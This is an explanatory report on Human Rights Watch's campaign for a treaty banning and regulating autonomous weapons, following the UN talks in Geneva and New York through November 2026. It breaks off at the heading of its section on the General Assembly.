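# Human Rights Watch's advocacy in the UN talks on autonomous weapons

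## What does Human Rights Watch ask for, and how do the two UN forums work?

Human Rights Watch is an international non-governmental organisation based in New York that investigates human rights abuses and presses governments to stop them. For more than 30 years it has also campaigned against weapons that harm civilians, including landmines, cluster munitions and incendiary weapons. In 2012 it began campaigning on autonomous weapons systems, which campaigners call "killer robots". It now asks governments to negotiate a treaty that would ban some of these weapons and regulate the rest.

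Governments have discussed autonomous weapons mainly in two UN forums. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, have held talks in Geneva since May 2014. The UN General Assembly in New York has passed resolutions on the subject. Human Rights Watch has no vote in either forum.

### Which weapons the demand covers

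An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once a person activates it, selects targets and applies force to them based on sensor data, without further human intervention. *A Hazard to Human Rights* (Human Rights Watch, 2025) describes how software identifies a target using input from cameras, radar or heat sensors, and the system then fires without an operator approving or reviewing the choice. The system therefore determines where, when and against what it uses force.

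Weapons with some of this autonomy have existed for years. The US Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome shoot down incoming missiles and rockets, and loitering munitions circle an area searching for targets. So far, militaries have mostly limited such systems to certain kinds of target, short periods and confined areas, and Human Rights Watch fears what will happen as those limits loosen.

A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition because a person picks the target and decides to fire. The same aircraft would meet the definition if software took over those two steps. The Mine Ban Treaty makes a similar distinction, prohibiting mines that go off when a person comes near but not those that a soldier detonates by remote control. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) cites this as evidence that states have previously used human control to separate acceptable weapons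 from unacceptable ones.

*Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a Human Rights Watch briefing for UN discussions that June, covers software that only suggests targets and leaves autonomous weapons to the proposed treaty. Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems, for example, draw inferences from data to classify people or objects, but a human still decides whether to attack. Human Rights Watch wants an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. The boundary between these tools and autonomous weapons is less firm in practice, because operators tend to defer to a machine's output, especially when they have little time to check it. Human Rights Watch therefore also asks states to make sure that life-and-death decisions do not become effectively automated.

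### The case for new law

The laws of war, or international humanitarian law, require attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and forbid attacks in which the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Human Rights Watch doubts that a machine could reliably follow these rules. Fighters often wear civilian clothes, and a soldier in uniform may be wounded or trying to surrender, so telling a lawful target from an unlawful one can depend on body language, tone of voice or knowledge of local culture. Weighing civilian harm against military advantage takes judgement about a particular attack at a particular moment. In a briefing paper for the CCW's sixth Review Conference, Human Rights Watch (2021) argued that nobody could program a robot in advance for the endless variety of situations it might face.

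Human Rights Watch is also concerned about accountability. A commander who deployed an autonomous weapon to commit a crime could be found guilty of it. But as Human Rights Watch (2020) pointed out, it would be legally difficult, and arguably unfair, to hold an operator responsible for actions by the machine that the operator could not foresee. In its May 2024 submission to the UN secretary-general, Human Rights Watch added that victims who sued the manufacturer would also face obstacles. The submission also covers security risks: an arms race, the spread of the weapons to governments and armed groups with no regard for the law, a lower threshold for going to war, and fighting that escalates too fast for people to control.

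Police use of autonomous weapons would have to meet a stricter standard, because outside armed conflict human rights law permits force only where it is necessary and proportionate, and lethal force only as a last resort to protect life. A police officer can sometimes calm a frightened or angry person by talking to them, and Human Rights Watch does not believe an autonomous weapon could. It also does not expect such a system to be able to tell a peaceful protest from a violent one, and it warns that the threat of these weapons alone could deter people from protesting.

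The underlying argument is about dignity. A machine cannot understand what a human life is worth, and when it chooses whom to kill, it reduces people to data points such as weight, heat or sound.

The doubts about distinguishing civilians and weighing harm are partly forecasts about technology, and better sensors and software could weaken them. Human soldiers and police also break the law, as Bonnie Docherty, lead author of *A Hazard to Human Rights*, admits. In the report's press release, *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), she replies that people are at least able to uphold rights and to understand the consequences of their actions. The dignity argument would apply even to a machine that never hit the wrong person, and it does much to explain why Human Rights Watch now wants to ban weapons that target people, whether or not a human keeps control of them.

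### From a pre-emptive ban to a treaty in three parts

On 19 November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report that they describe as the first major civil society study of the dangers of removing human control from the use of force. The original demand was simpler than the current one. In the accompanying press release, Human Rights Watch (2012) called on governments to "pre-emptively ban fully autonomous weapons", which it described as future weapons. The following April, Human Rights Watch (2013) pressed for a ban before investment, technological momentum and new military doctrine made the weapons impossible to stop. The subtitle of a December 2016 report still included the phrase "the Need for a Preemptive Ban".

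The model for this was the CCW's 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons, which the parties adopted before any army had used such weapons.

The change came in November 2019 with *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Docherty prepared the paper for the coalition with students from the Harvard clinic, and Human Rights Watch published its own text setting out the same proposal in June 2020. The treaty would apply to every weapon that selects and engages targets by processing sensor data, including those already in service, so that all problematic systems would be scrutinized. It would impose three kinds of obligation.

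The first is a general duty to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force. Because the duty governs conduct rather than particular technologies, the drafters hoped it would cover future inventions and apply to policing as well as war. The second is a set of prohibitions on developing, producing and using weapons that are unacceptable by their nature, such as a system whose machine learning is so complex that its users cannot understand or predict what it will do. The third is a set of positive obligations on states, in effect regulations, for the remaining systems, which a person can use with proper control but might also use without it. An air-defence gun that fires only at missiles would presumably belong in this group.

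The ban remained as one part of a larger structure. The drafters wrote that the prohibitions and regulations together would "effectively" ban fully autonomous weapons by outlawing some systems outright and forbidding certain uses of the others.

Human Rights Watch's position on autonomous weapons systems that target people became firmer over the next two years. In the 2019 paper, Human Rights Watch wrote that the prohibitions "could also extend" to these systems, and it kept the "could" in June 2020. In October 2020, *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* listed the weapons the treaty would prohibit, including those that use data such as weight, heat or sound to select human targets. In December 2021, Human Rights Watch asked without qualification for a ban on autonomous weapons systems that target people, and *A Hazard to Human Rights* repeats the demand.

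In September 2026, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) cited growing reports that armies were already using autonomous weapons on the battlefield, so the word "pre-emptive" has lost much of its meaning.

The whole proposal depends on "meaningful human control", which it divides into decision-making, technical and operational components, none of them sufficient alone. The operator should understand the surroundings and what the system might identify as a target, and have enough time to deliberate. The weapon should be predictable and reliable, pass relevant information to its operator, and allow a human to intervene after activation. There should also be limits on how long the weapon runs, how large an area it covers and what types of target it may attack. The proposal uses "control" because the word is stronger than alternatives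 such as "intervention" or "judgement" and already familiar in international law. It adds "meaningful" to rule out control that exists only in form.

The proposal sets no numerical limits, such as a maximum flight time or search area, and leaves such details to the negotiators. Docherty came closest to a threshold in a May 2025 statement to a consultation on the Geneva talks. Speaking for Human Rights Watch, she accepted that human control need not be absolute. She said that how useful a "kill switch" is depends on how much time the operator has to use it, and that limits set in advance are less useful the earlier someone sets them. People should exercise control "at the time of attack, not long before", she said, because only then can they judge whether the civilian harm would be excessive. Taken literally, a munition that searches for targets for hours after launch would have difficulty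 meeting this standard, even inside a well-chosen area.

### Taking part without a vote

Human Rights Watch holds consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council, a form of accreditation for non-governmental organisations. Its staff can speak in the autonomous weapons meetings but cannot adopt or block decisions, so their influence depends on persuading the delegations that can.

Human Rights Watch does some of its advocacy by speaking at the meetings. Its *Killer Robots* page lists statements made between November 2024 and January 2026, four of them in CCW meetings or consultations and three at the General Assembly's first meeting on autonomous weapons, held in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025. At the New York meeting, Docherty addressed the legal questions and Mary Wareham the humanitarian and ethical ones.

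The research behind the statements comes largely from the partnership with Harvard. Between 2012 and 2024 Human Rights Watch published more than two dozen reports on the subject, most of them with its clinic. The organisation often publishes shortly before UN meetings. The 61-page *A Hazard to Human Rights* appeared on 28 April 2025, two weeks before the New York meeting, where Docherty was scheduled to present it at a lunchtime side event with Amnesty International, the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Stop Killer Robots coalition. The 2021 briefing paper came out less than two weeks before that year's Review Conference, and *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* appeared on 12 November 2026, the week before the next Review Conference. Human Rights Watch also responds to formal invitations. Its 2024 submission answered a General Assembly resolution that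 asked the secretary-general to gather views from states and other stakeholders.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has probably mattered as much as any of these. Human Rights Watch founded the coalition with six other non-governmental organisations in October 2012, a month before *Losing Humanity* came out, and it launched publicly in April 2013. Human Rights Watch described itself as the campaign's coordinator in its 2014 report *Shaking the Foundations*. The coalition, now called Stop Killer Robots, had more than 300 member organisations by June 2026.

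Coordinating the campaign gave Human Rights Watch unusual influence over its common position. In 2024 Human Rights Watch told the UN that it endorsed the campaign's call for a treaty, a programme that its own staff had helped to write. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the two reached the same view independently.

Steve Goose, Wareham and Docherty have done much of the work. Goose ran the organisation's Arms Division from 2002 until April 2024 and then became arms campaigns director. According to Human Rights Watch's profile *Stephen Goose*, he was closely involved in three earlier weapons bans, the blinding lasers protocol, the landmine treaty and the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. Wareham was the campaign's founding coordinator from 2012 to 2021 and later a deputy director of the organisation's Crisis, Conflict and Arms Division, but had left that post by early 2026.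 Docherty, the main legal author, is senior arms adviser at Human Rights Watch and a lecturer at Harvard Law School, where she directs the clinic's Armed Conflict and Civilian Protection Initiative. Verity Coyle, who came from Amnesty International, now oversees the work on autonomous weapons as deputy director for arms, according to Human Rights Watch's profile *Verity Coyle*.

### Consensus in Geneva, majority in New York

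The CCW has 128 parties, formally called High Contracting Parties. Since 2017 they have discussed autonomous weapons in a Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to all of them. An agreed mandate sets the group's task and deadline. A Review Conference, held about every five years, can set a new mandate, including one to negotiate a protocol.

The parties decide by consensus at each of these steps, so any one of them can block a proposal that all the others support, although Human Rights Watch calls them the convention's "voting members". States in Geneva have also concentrated on the narrower subject of armed conflict and the laws of war, whereas Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that binds the police as well.

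States can adopt strong law by consensus, as the blinding lasers protocol shows, but only if every state with a stake in the weapon drops its objections. Human Rights Watch accuses a handful of major military powers that are investing in autonomous weapons of repeatedly using the consensus rule to block negotiations.

Every UN member state has a vote in the General Assembly in New York, and a majority can pass a resolution. Drafts go first to the First Committee, which handles disarmament, and then to the full Assembly. On 2 December 2024 the Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it. In Geneva, Russia's objection alone would have been enough to block a decision. The resolution led to the May 2025 meeting.

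The Assembly's weakness is that its resolutions on such matters are recommendations, so none of the 166 governments took on a legal duty to change its weapons programme. However, the Assembly can start negotiations on a treaty or adopt the text of one, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Such a treaty binds the states that join it. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) names voting as one of four features that help produce strong treaties quickly, along with a common purpose, clear deadlines and openness to all.

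A majority of states can write a treaty without the countries that build the weapons, but Human Rights Watch argues that the stigma created by a ban affects those countries too. Its best example, in the 2021 briefing paper, was the United States, which never joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions but had launched only one cluster munition strike since states adopted it in 2008. The example is weaker now because Russia, which also stayed outside the convention, has used cluster munitions extensively in Ukraine. Human Rights Watch itself published a report on cluster munition attacks there in May 2022.

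## What has Human Rights Watch pressed for in the Geneva talks, and with what result?

Since 2014 Human Rights Watch has asked the CCW's parties for new law on autonomous weapons. At every major decision the parties have agreed to keep talking, but they have not agreed to negotiate a treaty. The talks have still progressed from informal discussions to a shared text in September 2026, and two months later the parties agreed to work on an "instrument" but left its legal force open.

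### From informal meetings to guiding principles

In November 2013 the parties asked their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. Experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and reported to the parties' own meetings, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Human Rights Watch used the sessions to argue for a pre-emptive ban. *Shaking the Foundations*, on human rights law, came out in time for the 2014 meeting, and *Mind the Gap*, on accountability, in time for the 2015 meeting.

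Campaigners also wanted a formal body, because an informal meeting could not draft a treaty. In December 2016, the Fifth Review Conference created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), but its task was to build on the earlier discussions and did not include drafting a ban.

By mid-2019 Human Rights Watch was losing patience. In its *Statement to the CCW Consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, Mary Wareham, speaking for the whole campaign, refused to comment on most of a six-page draft of conclusions, saying that only one paragraph mattered. That paragraph proposed two more years of talks to "work towards developing a framework", and she asked what that meant. The draft also mentioned a "normative instrument", which she took to mean a non-binding one. She feared that governments would use such weak measures to justify further investment in the weapons.

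Her objection did not change the outcome. That November the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. They also gave the GGE two more years to work on a "normative and operational framework". The principles have been somewhat useful as common ground, and India still describes later work as building on them, but they imposed no new obligations on states.

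### The 2021 Review Conference

Human Rights Watch asked the Sixth Review Conference, which met from 13 to 17 December 2021, to open negotiations, and set out its case in a briefing paper, *Crunch Time on Killer Robots*. At the GGE's September session, most of the states that spoke had called for a legally binding instrument, and Brazil, Chile and Mexico had urged the parties to start negotiating one. But Human Rights Watch thought success unlikely because of the consensus rule and opposition from a few military powers, most notably India, Russia and the United States.

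It was right. The Japan Times reported that Japan, the United States and other countries had blocked any move towards binding measures. The newspaper's list of opponents differs from Human Rights Watch's, and the parties do not vote, so there is no official tally of which ones would have accepted a treaty.

The conference instead told the GGE to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". The GGE's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) opens with this decision. The group could take the CCW's existing protocols as an example, so a treaty remained possible, but the mandate did not require one.

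### Does existing law suffice?

Russia and the United States defend these refusals by arguing that humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons and that states need to apply it rather than add to it. Russia repeated this in September 2026 at a preparatory meeting for the next Review Conference. According to the transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Russian delegate saw no convincing case for extra restrictions or prohibitions. He accepted that human control matters but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. He also said the weapons had "big advantages" that could reduce harm.

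In a 2018 working paper on "humanitarian benefits", the United States argued at length that forces could hit military objectives more accurately, and with less danger to nearby civilians, by using software that identifies, tracks and engages targets automatically.

Human Rights Watch argues that the existing rules should be clarified because states disagree about what they require of autonomous weapons. It adds that humanitarian law leaves questions of ethics, accountability and policing unanswered.

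Nobody in Geneva disputes that humanitarian law applies, but states disagree about whether it gives enough guidance. Some statements by opponents of a treaty help Human Rights Watch's case that it does not. In September 2026 the US delegate said that the GGE needed more time to work out how existing rules apply to the use of these weapons and when states should review modified systems. Türkiye, which also opposes a treaty, went further on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. It accepted the GGE's language on legal reviews of weapons only to the extent of its own obligations, and pointed out that it has not joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, whose Article 36 requires states to review new weapons. The United States has not joined the protocol either, so existing law does not impose the same obligations on every state.

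This does not prove that states need a treaty, since they could agree on an interpretation of the rules or compare how they apply them, as the United States has proposed. Human Rights Watch rejected that course in its *Statement to Convention on Conventional Weapons Annual Meeting Discussion* in November 2024, saying that the time for principles, best practices and other voluntary measures had passed. That is a political judgement about what will restrain governments, and the law alone cannot settle it.

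The American argument about precision has some force, since a munition that corrects its own aim may well kill fewer bystanders than an unguided shell. But an accurate weapon can still select the wrong target, such as a soldier who is surrendering. Accuracy also doesn't address the dignity argument against weapons that target people, which is where the two sides are furthest apart.

### A draft text and the problem of access

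A meeting in November 2023 led to more concrete talks, although the meeting itself went badly for campaigners. Russia objected to the participation of observers, including non-governmental organisations. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes* reports that the parties then held the whole meeting informally and negotiated its outcome behind closed doors.

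States in the Geneva talks agreed on a three-year mandate, which the CCW's *Final report* (2025) quotes. The GGE was to formulate by consensus, if possible before the end of 2025, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". That wording allowed supporters and opponents of a treaty to work on the same document, since the elements could end up in a protocol or a declaration.

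The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a draft of these elements, which became known as the rolling text, in the second session of 2024 and kept revising it. The group met formally for 30 days over the three years, and the chair held many informal consultations between sessions. Human Rights Watch complained in November 2024 that he had consulted parties and observers separately that year. A year later the parties' annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. Delegations skipped the general debate and set the dates for 2026.

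Human Rights Watch commented in detail on the GGE's *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 at an online consultation for observers on 28 January 2026 (Acheson, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*). The text described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Human Rights Watch thought this captured the general idea, but it wanted to drop the word "lethal" and worried that some states might use "identify" to narrow the range of weapons covered.

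Human Rights Watch's larger complaint was that the draft's prohibitions mostly repeated humanitarian law. It asked for two new prohibitions, one on systems that target people and one on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control. The draft required states to preserve control but did not clearly forbid weapons that made control impossible. Human Rights Watch would accept the draft's wording, "context-appropriate human judgment and control", if the prohibition itself was clear. It also wanted the chair to restore a sentence from an earlier version requiring a weapon's effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using it.

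Human Rights Watch got the substance of that sentence back for a time, when the chair's draft final report again required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) lists the draft as circulating on 7 July. In an August working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) singled out the paragraph containing this requirement. It said that the requirement, read together with a ban on using weapons whose effects attackers cannot anticipate and limit, put the existing rule against indiscriminate attacks into practice.

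Human Rights Watch changed tactics when the GGE met for its final week. On 1 September Bonnie Docherty urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or in a stronger form. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), she still asked for a ban on weapons that target people and for references to human rights law, but said these changes "can wait for negotiations". Most of her statement defended provisions already in the draft: oversight by a responsible chain of command; limits on the time, space and number of attacks; a means of switching the weapon off; and a rule that only a human could change a system's targets or mission.

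### The night of 4 September 2026

On Friday, the last day of the talks, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported doubts that they would end in agreement. That evening, Robert in den Bosch proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device for finishing work after the official deadline, and sent delegates to another room. They adopted the report in the early hours of 5 September, though it is officially dated 4 September.

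The Washington Post later described the final day, citing documents and three people familiar with the talks. Tan's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026) relayed its account for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. According to the Post, US and Russian diplomats heavily changed the text in a closed session, with the UN's cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. Each country had about ten lawyers working on the text, almost twice as many people as other delegations had, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up. The deletions included a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI, as IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) also notes. Austria publicly supported part of this account a week later, when it complained that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

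The table compares Human Rights Watch's main requests in 2026 with the adopted report, as Human Rights Watch and the delegations described it.

| What Human Rights Watch asked for | What the adopted report contains |
|---|---|
| A broad characterisation of the weapons, without the word "lethal" | A broad characterisation of "lethal" systems |
| The word "human" attached to both "judgment" and "control" | "Control and human judgment" |
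| A ban on systems that target people (in September, left for negotiations) | No such ban |
| Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable systems | No reference to these qualities |
| A reference to all applicable international law | Humanitarian law only |
| Ethical considerations | No reference |
| Full weight for measures to prevent harm throughout a weapon's life | Some such measures, but no reference to design and development |

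Human Rights Watch welcomed the report's characterisation, its statement that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and its restrictions on weapons that cannot comply. The characterisation is wider than it might have been because, as In den Bosch put on record, it depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. He also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets" that the attackers have determined. A munition sent against one particular tank formation would apparently fall outside the characterisation, while one sent to look for any tanks in an area would fall inside it.

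Some of the losses in the table are only partial. In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the report still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects. This requirement covers part of what "predictable" and "explainable" would have covered, but it sets no standard for how reliably the weapon works. But France listed limits on a system changing its own mission parameters among the missing elements, and Docherty had specifically asked states to keep those limits.

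The US delegation said that the group had run out of time to agree on some topics. Domestic policy may also have mattered, because the US government was rewriting its own rules on autonomous weapons and had an obvious reason not to endorse the old ones in Geneva. According to the Washington Post, President Trump had ordered the Pentagon in June to revise its 2023 directive, which contained provisions similar to several that the diplomats deleted. The new version had not appeared by late September.

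Human Rights Watch called the report "significantly watered down" but still a sufficient foundation for negotiations. That judgment makes sense if negotiators can put the missing provisions back. A treaty with only the September elements would add little to humanitarian law, which was Human Rights Watch's criticism of the draft in January.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The GGE recommended that the Review Conference endorse its elements and decide by consensus how to continue. At the preparatory meeting, states disagreed widely about how to continue. Austria said that another mandate only to deliberate would solve nothing, and South Africa wanted a clear mandate to negotiate. Panama doubted that continuing the same talks was worth the cost, and suggested cutting them to five days at most if the parties would not negotiate. Russia wanted the GGE to remain "a forum for discussions". India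 also wanted it to continue deliberating and warned against stigmatising new technology. The United States asked for a multi-year mandate with more meetings each year and subgroups on legal and technical questions. It spoke of developing an instrument but did not say that it should be binding. France was willing to negotiate but also to look for something that everyone could accept.

The conference opened on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarised the Guardian's reporting. This was essentially what Human Rights Watch wanted. Four days before the conference opened, it had warned that a failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed" to autonomous weapons.

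The proposal failed. The conference ended shortly before five in the morning on 21 November, with a mandate for the experts "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument during 2027 and 2028. The mandate leaves open whether the instrument will carry any legal obligations.

News reports differ on who was responsible for the collapse. The Guardian attributed it to Russian objections, while The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) named both the United States and Russia as opponents of a binding agreement. The result is closer to the US delegation's September outline than to Russia's forum for discussion, which suggests that Russia also gave some ground.

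The conference president, Julien Thöni, described the decision as an agreement to start drafting. He said the experts would now have to work out which weapons states might ban on the basis of humanitarian law and which they should regulate. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but said one could see the glass as half full or half empty. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement in 2026. Negotiators who spoke to NPR considered the compromise better than nothing and a sign that UN disarmament talks could still work.

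The GGE's mandates give this reading some support, having moved from "possible measures" in 2021 to "elements of an instrument" in 2023 and now to an instrument itself. The verb "elaborate" is not necessarily weak either, since the committee that the General Assembly set up in 2019 to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime produced a treaty. But that committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention, and it could vote if consensus failed. The experts in Geneva have neither advantage, so a single party could still insist on a nonbinding text in 2028 or block any text.

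Human Rights Watch called the outcome "disappointing", and Stop Killer Robots said that the "watered-down mandate" did not really open the way to a binding instrument. Wareham had made much the same complaint in 2019, when the parties were also considering two more years of work on something of uncertain legal force.

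## Why did Human Rights Watch look beyond Geneva?

By November 2026 Human Rights Watch had spent several years trying to move the negotiations out of Geneva. In its December 2021 briefing paper, it said willing states could negotiate instead through a stand-alone process or the UN General Assembly. It developed the idea in *An Agenda for Action*, a 40-page report published with the Harvard clinic on 10 November 2022. In the press release, Human Rights Watch (2022) pointed out that states had used the first route for landmines and cluster munitions and the second for the ban on nuclear weapons. Six days after the report came out, it took this message to the CCW's annual meeting, where Human Rights Watch (2022) told the parties that every further year in Geneva gave developers more time to perfect the weapons.

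### The argument for leaving

Human Rights Watch first pointed to the disagreement among the parties in Geneva. In July 2022 eight states proposed a protocol with prohibitions and regulations, and seven European states called for a similar combination. But a group of six led by the United States had already offered "principles and best practices", Britain preferred a manual on how existing law applies, and Russia opposed any new rules. Some delegations did not accept that the weapons were a problem. Russia said that machines, unlike people, cannot "panic", and Cuba replied that the human tendency to panic might be a good thing.

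Under the consensus rule, this disagreement brought the talks to a standstill. In March 2022 Russia refused to adopt the GGE's agenda because its representatives could not travel to Geneva, ostensibly due to sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine. The group lost two of its five days to the dispute and spent the other three in closed informal sessions. Human Rights Watch also argued that consensus favours major powers, which can block a proposal without much hesitation, while a small state that does so risks alienating its allies.

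The parties had no deadline, and in July they could not agree whether to meet for 10 or 20 days the following year. At the same session, Russia and India interrupted a non-governmental organisation's speech, arguing that civil society had no right to comment on the draft report. The chair let the speaker continue after many states, including the United States, objected to the interruption.

Human Rights Watch concluded that the Geneva talks would produce a voluntary commitment at best. It advised the states that wanted a treaty to negotiate one among themselves, with a deadline and majority voting, and to let other states join later.

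The forecast was slightly too pessimistic about the GGE, which got a deadline in 2023 and agreed on a text in 2026. The complaint about consensus has proved more accurate. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, quoted Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, who said that Russia blocked the opening session of the November 2026 Review Conference over the European Union's right to speak. Rauf added that the conference never formally adopted its agenda and that delegates worked informally all week. Russia had used much the same tactic in March 2022.

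### How states banned landmines and cluster munitions

The CCW's first Review Conference, in the mid-1990s, amended the convention's protocol on landmines but did not ban them. In October 1996, 75 states that wanted a ban met in Ottawa. At the end of the meeting, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to return by the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. They worked on the text at meetings the following spring and negotiated the final version in Oslo in less than three weeks that September. When the treaty opened for signature in Ottawa in December, 121 states signed it.

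The organisers of the Oslo talks let a government take full part only if it signed a declaration committing it to conclude a treaty that year. Other governments could attend only as observers. A two-thirds majority could settle disputes over substance, though the negotiators never needed to vote.

Norway used much the same method a decade later. At the CCW's third Review Conference in 2006, months after Israel's widespread use of cluster munitions in Lebanon, several states blocked a proposal to negotiate a protocol on these weapons. Norway announced on the last day that it would start its own process. In February 2007, 46 states endorsed the goal of a treaty by the end of 2008, and 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin on 30 May 2008. Norway led the process with a core group of Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru. Together they wrote the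 drafts themselves and avoided the UN practice of keeping every rival wording, including the weakest, in square brackets.

Human Rights Watch cites the nuclear weapons ban as a precedent for using the General Assembly. The Assembly voted in 2016, with 123 states in favor, to convene a negotiating conference. The conference met for about four weeks in 2017, without the nuclear-armed states, and adopted a treaty with one vote against and one abstention. Under a consensus rule, the single opponent could have blocked it. Human Rights Watch considered it a drawback that the conference excluded civil society and the Red Cross from the meetings that settled the final text.

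Human Rights Watch drew mostly procedural lessons from these cases. The organisers set a date, allowed votes and admitted states that already shared the goal, and they finished within seven to 15 months. Even when nobody calls a vote, the possibility of one gives a government that expects to lose a reason to compromise. On the day the report came out, Common Dreams (2022) quoted Bonnie Docherty as saying there was "ample precedent" for such a process.

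The precedents are good evidence that states can write a strong treaty this way, but they are all successes, so they are little help in estimating how often such attempts fail. The campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions also had survivors who told diplomats what the weapons had done to them, while in 2022 campaigners against autonomous weapons were still warning mainly about future harm.

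### Would such a treaty change anything?

The obvious objection is that a treaty would bind the countries that build the weapons only if they joined it, and they have given little sign that they would. When the Review Conference opened, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the United States was likely to oppose even starting talks on a binding treaty.

Human Rights Watch replied that some of these countries might take part. More than half of the states with cluster munition stockpiles joined the Oslo process, as did two-thirds of the producers and users. It added that if the military powers did stay away, the remaining states could agree on stricter rules. These two replies do not fit together very well, since a government that joins to protect its weapons programme will try to weaken the text, and one that stays out escapes the obligations.

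The more important reply concerns stigma, which Human Rights Watch expects to affect governments outside a treaty too. It reported in 2022 that many of the 47 countries that had cluster munitions but had not joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions were phasing them out, and that no party to the convention had used them since its adoption. By then, the Mine Ban Treaty had 164 parties, which had destroyed more than 55 million mines.

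Events since 2022 have weakened this argument. Russia has used cluster munitions in Ukraine, and Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in 2025. Lithuania, Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Poland have since left the Mine Ban Treaty, all citing the threat from Russia. The great majority of members have stayed, so the norm has not collapsed. But the five that left are democracies that had accepted the stigma and then decided they needed the weapons, and a government that feels threatened may well see autonomous weapons as more useful than landmines.

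Another objection is that it is harder to say exactly what a treaty on autonomous weapons should ban than it was for landmines. In 2021 the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the campaign against killer robots with earlier disarmament campaigns and warned against copying their strategy. A landmine is an object that a state can count and destroy, whereas autonomy is a function that engineers can add to many different weapons. The same drone might attack with an operator's approval one day and without it the next.

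Human Rights Watch's proposal partly addresses this. It told the CCW parties in 2022 that a treaty would stigmatise "the removal of human control", a practice that could occur with any weapon. The treaty's general duty to maintain meaningful human control would also apply to any weapon. But violations would be hard to detect, which would make the norm difficult to enforce. Outsiders can find the remains of a cluster bomb in a field, but they may never learn whether a person approved a drone strike.

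Some governments that already supported a treaty had told Human Rights Watch privately that starting a second process would look like bad faith towards the CCW. Human Rights Watch argued that the goal mattered more than the forum, and that the guiding principles of 2019 call the CCW "an appropriate framework", which leaves room for others. It answered doubts about the legitimacy of a treaty made outside the UN by pointing out that the Mine Ban Treaty had far more parties than the CCW, which then had 126.

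### From Costa Rica to Vienna

Several governments soon held their own meetings. In February 2023, Costa Rica hosted Latin American and Caribbean states, which issued the Belén Communiqué. Luxembourg held a conference that April. In September, the Caribbean Community adopted a declaration in Trinidad and Tobago, and in December, the Philippines hosted states from the Indo-Pacific. West African states met in Freetown, Sierra Leone, in April 2024 and issued a communiqué. Human Rights Watch reported that most of these regional meetings produced texts calling for the urgent negotiation of a binding instrument with prohibitions and restrictions.

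The largest conference took place in Vienna in late April 2024, with more than 1,000 representatives from 144 countries. It ended with a non-binding summary by its Austrian chair.

That August, Human Rights Watch again urged states to negotiate in a new forum, citing the conferences as a sign of growing interest in a treaty. The conferences gave small countries, including some outside the CCW, a chance to take a position. But none of the hosts set a date for a treaty and invited the states that accepted it to negotiate, as Canada had done in 1996 and Norway in 2007. Without a government willing to do that, a stand-alone treaty process remained a proposal.

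### What the General Assembly did

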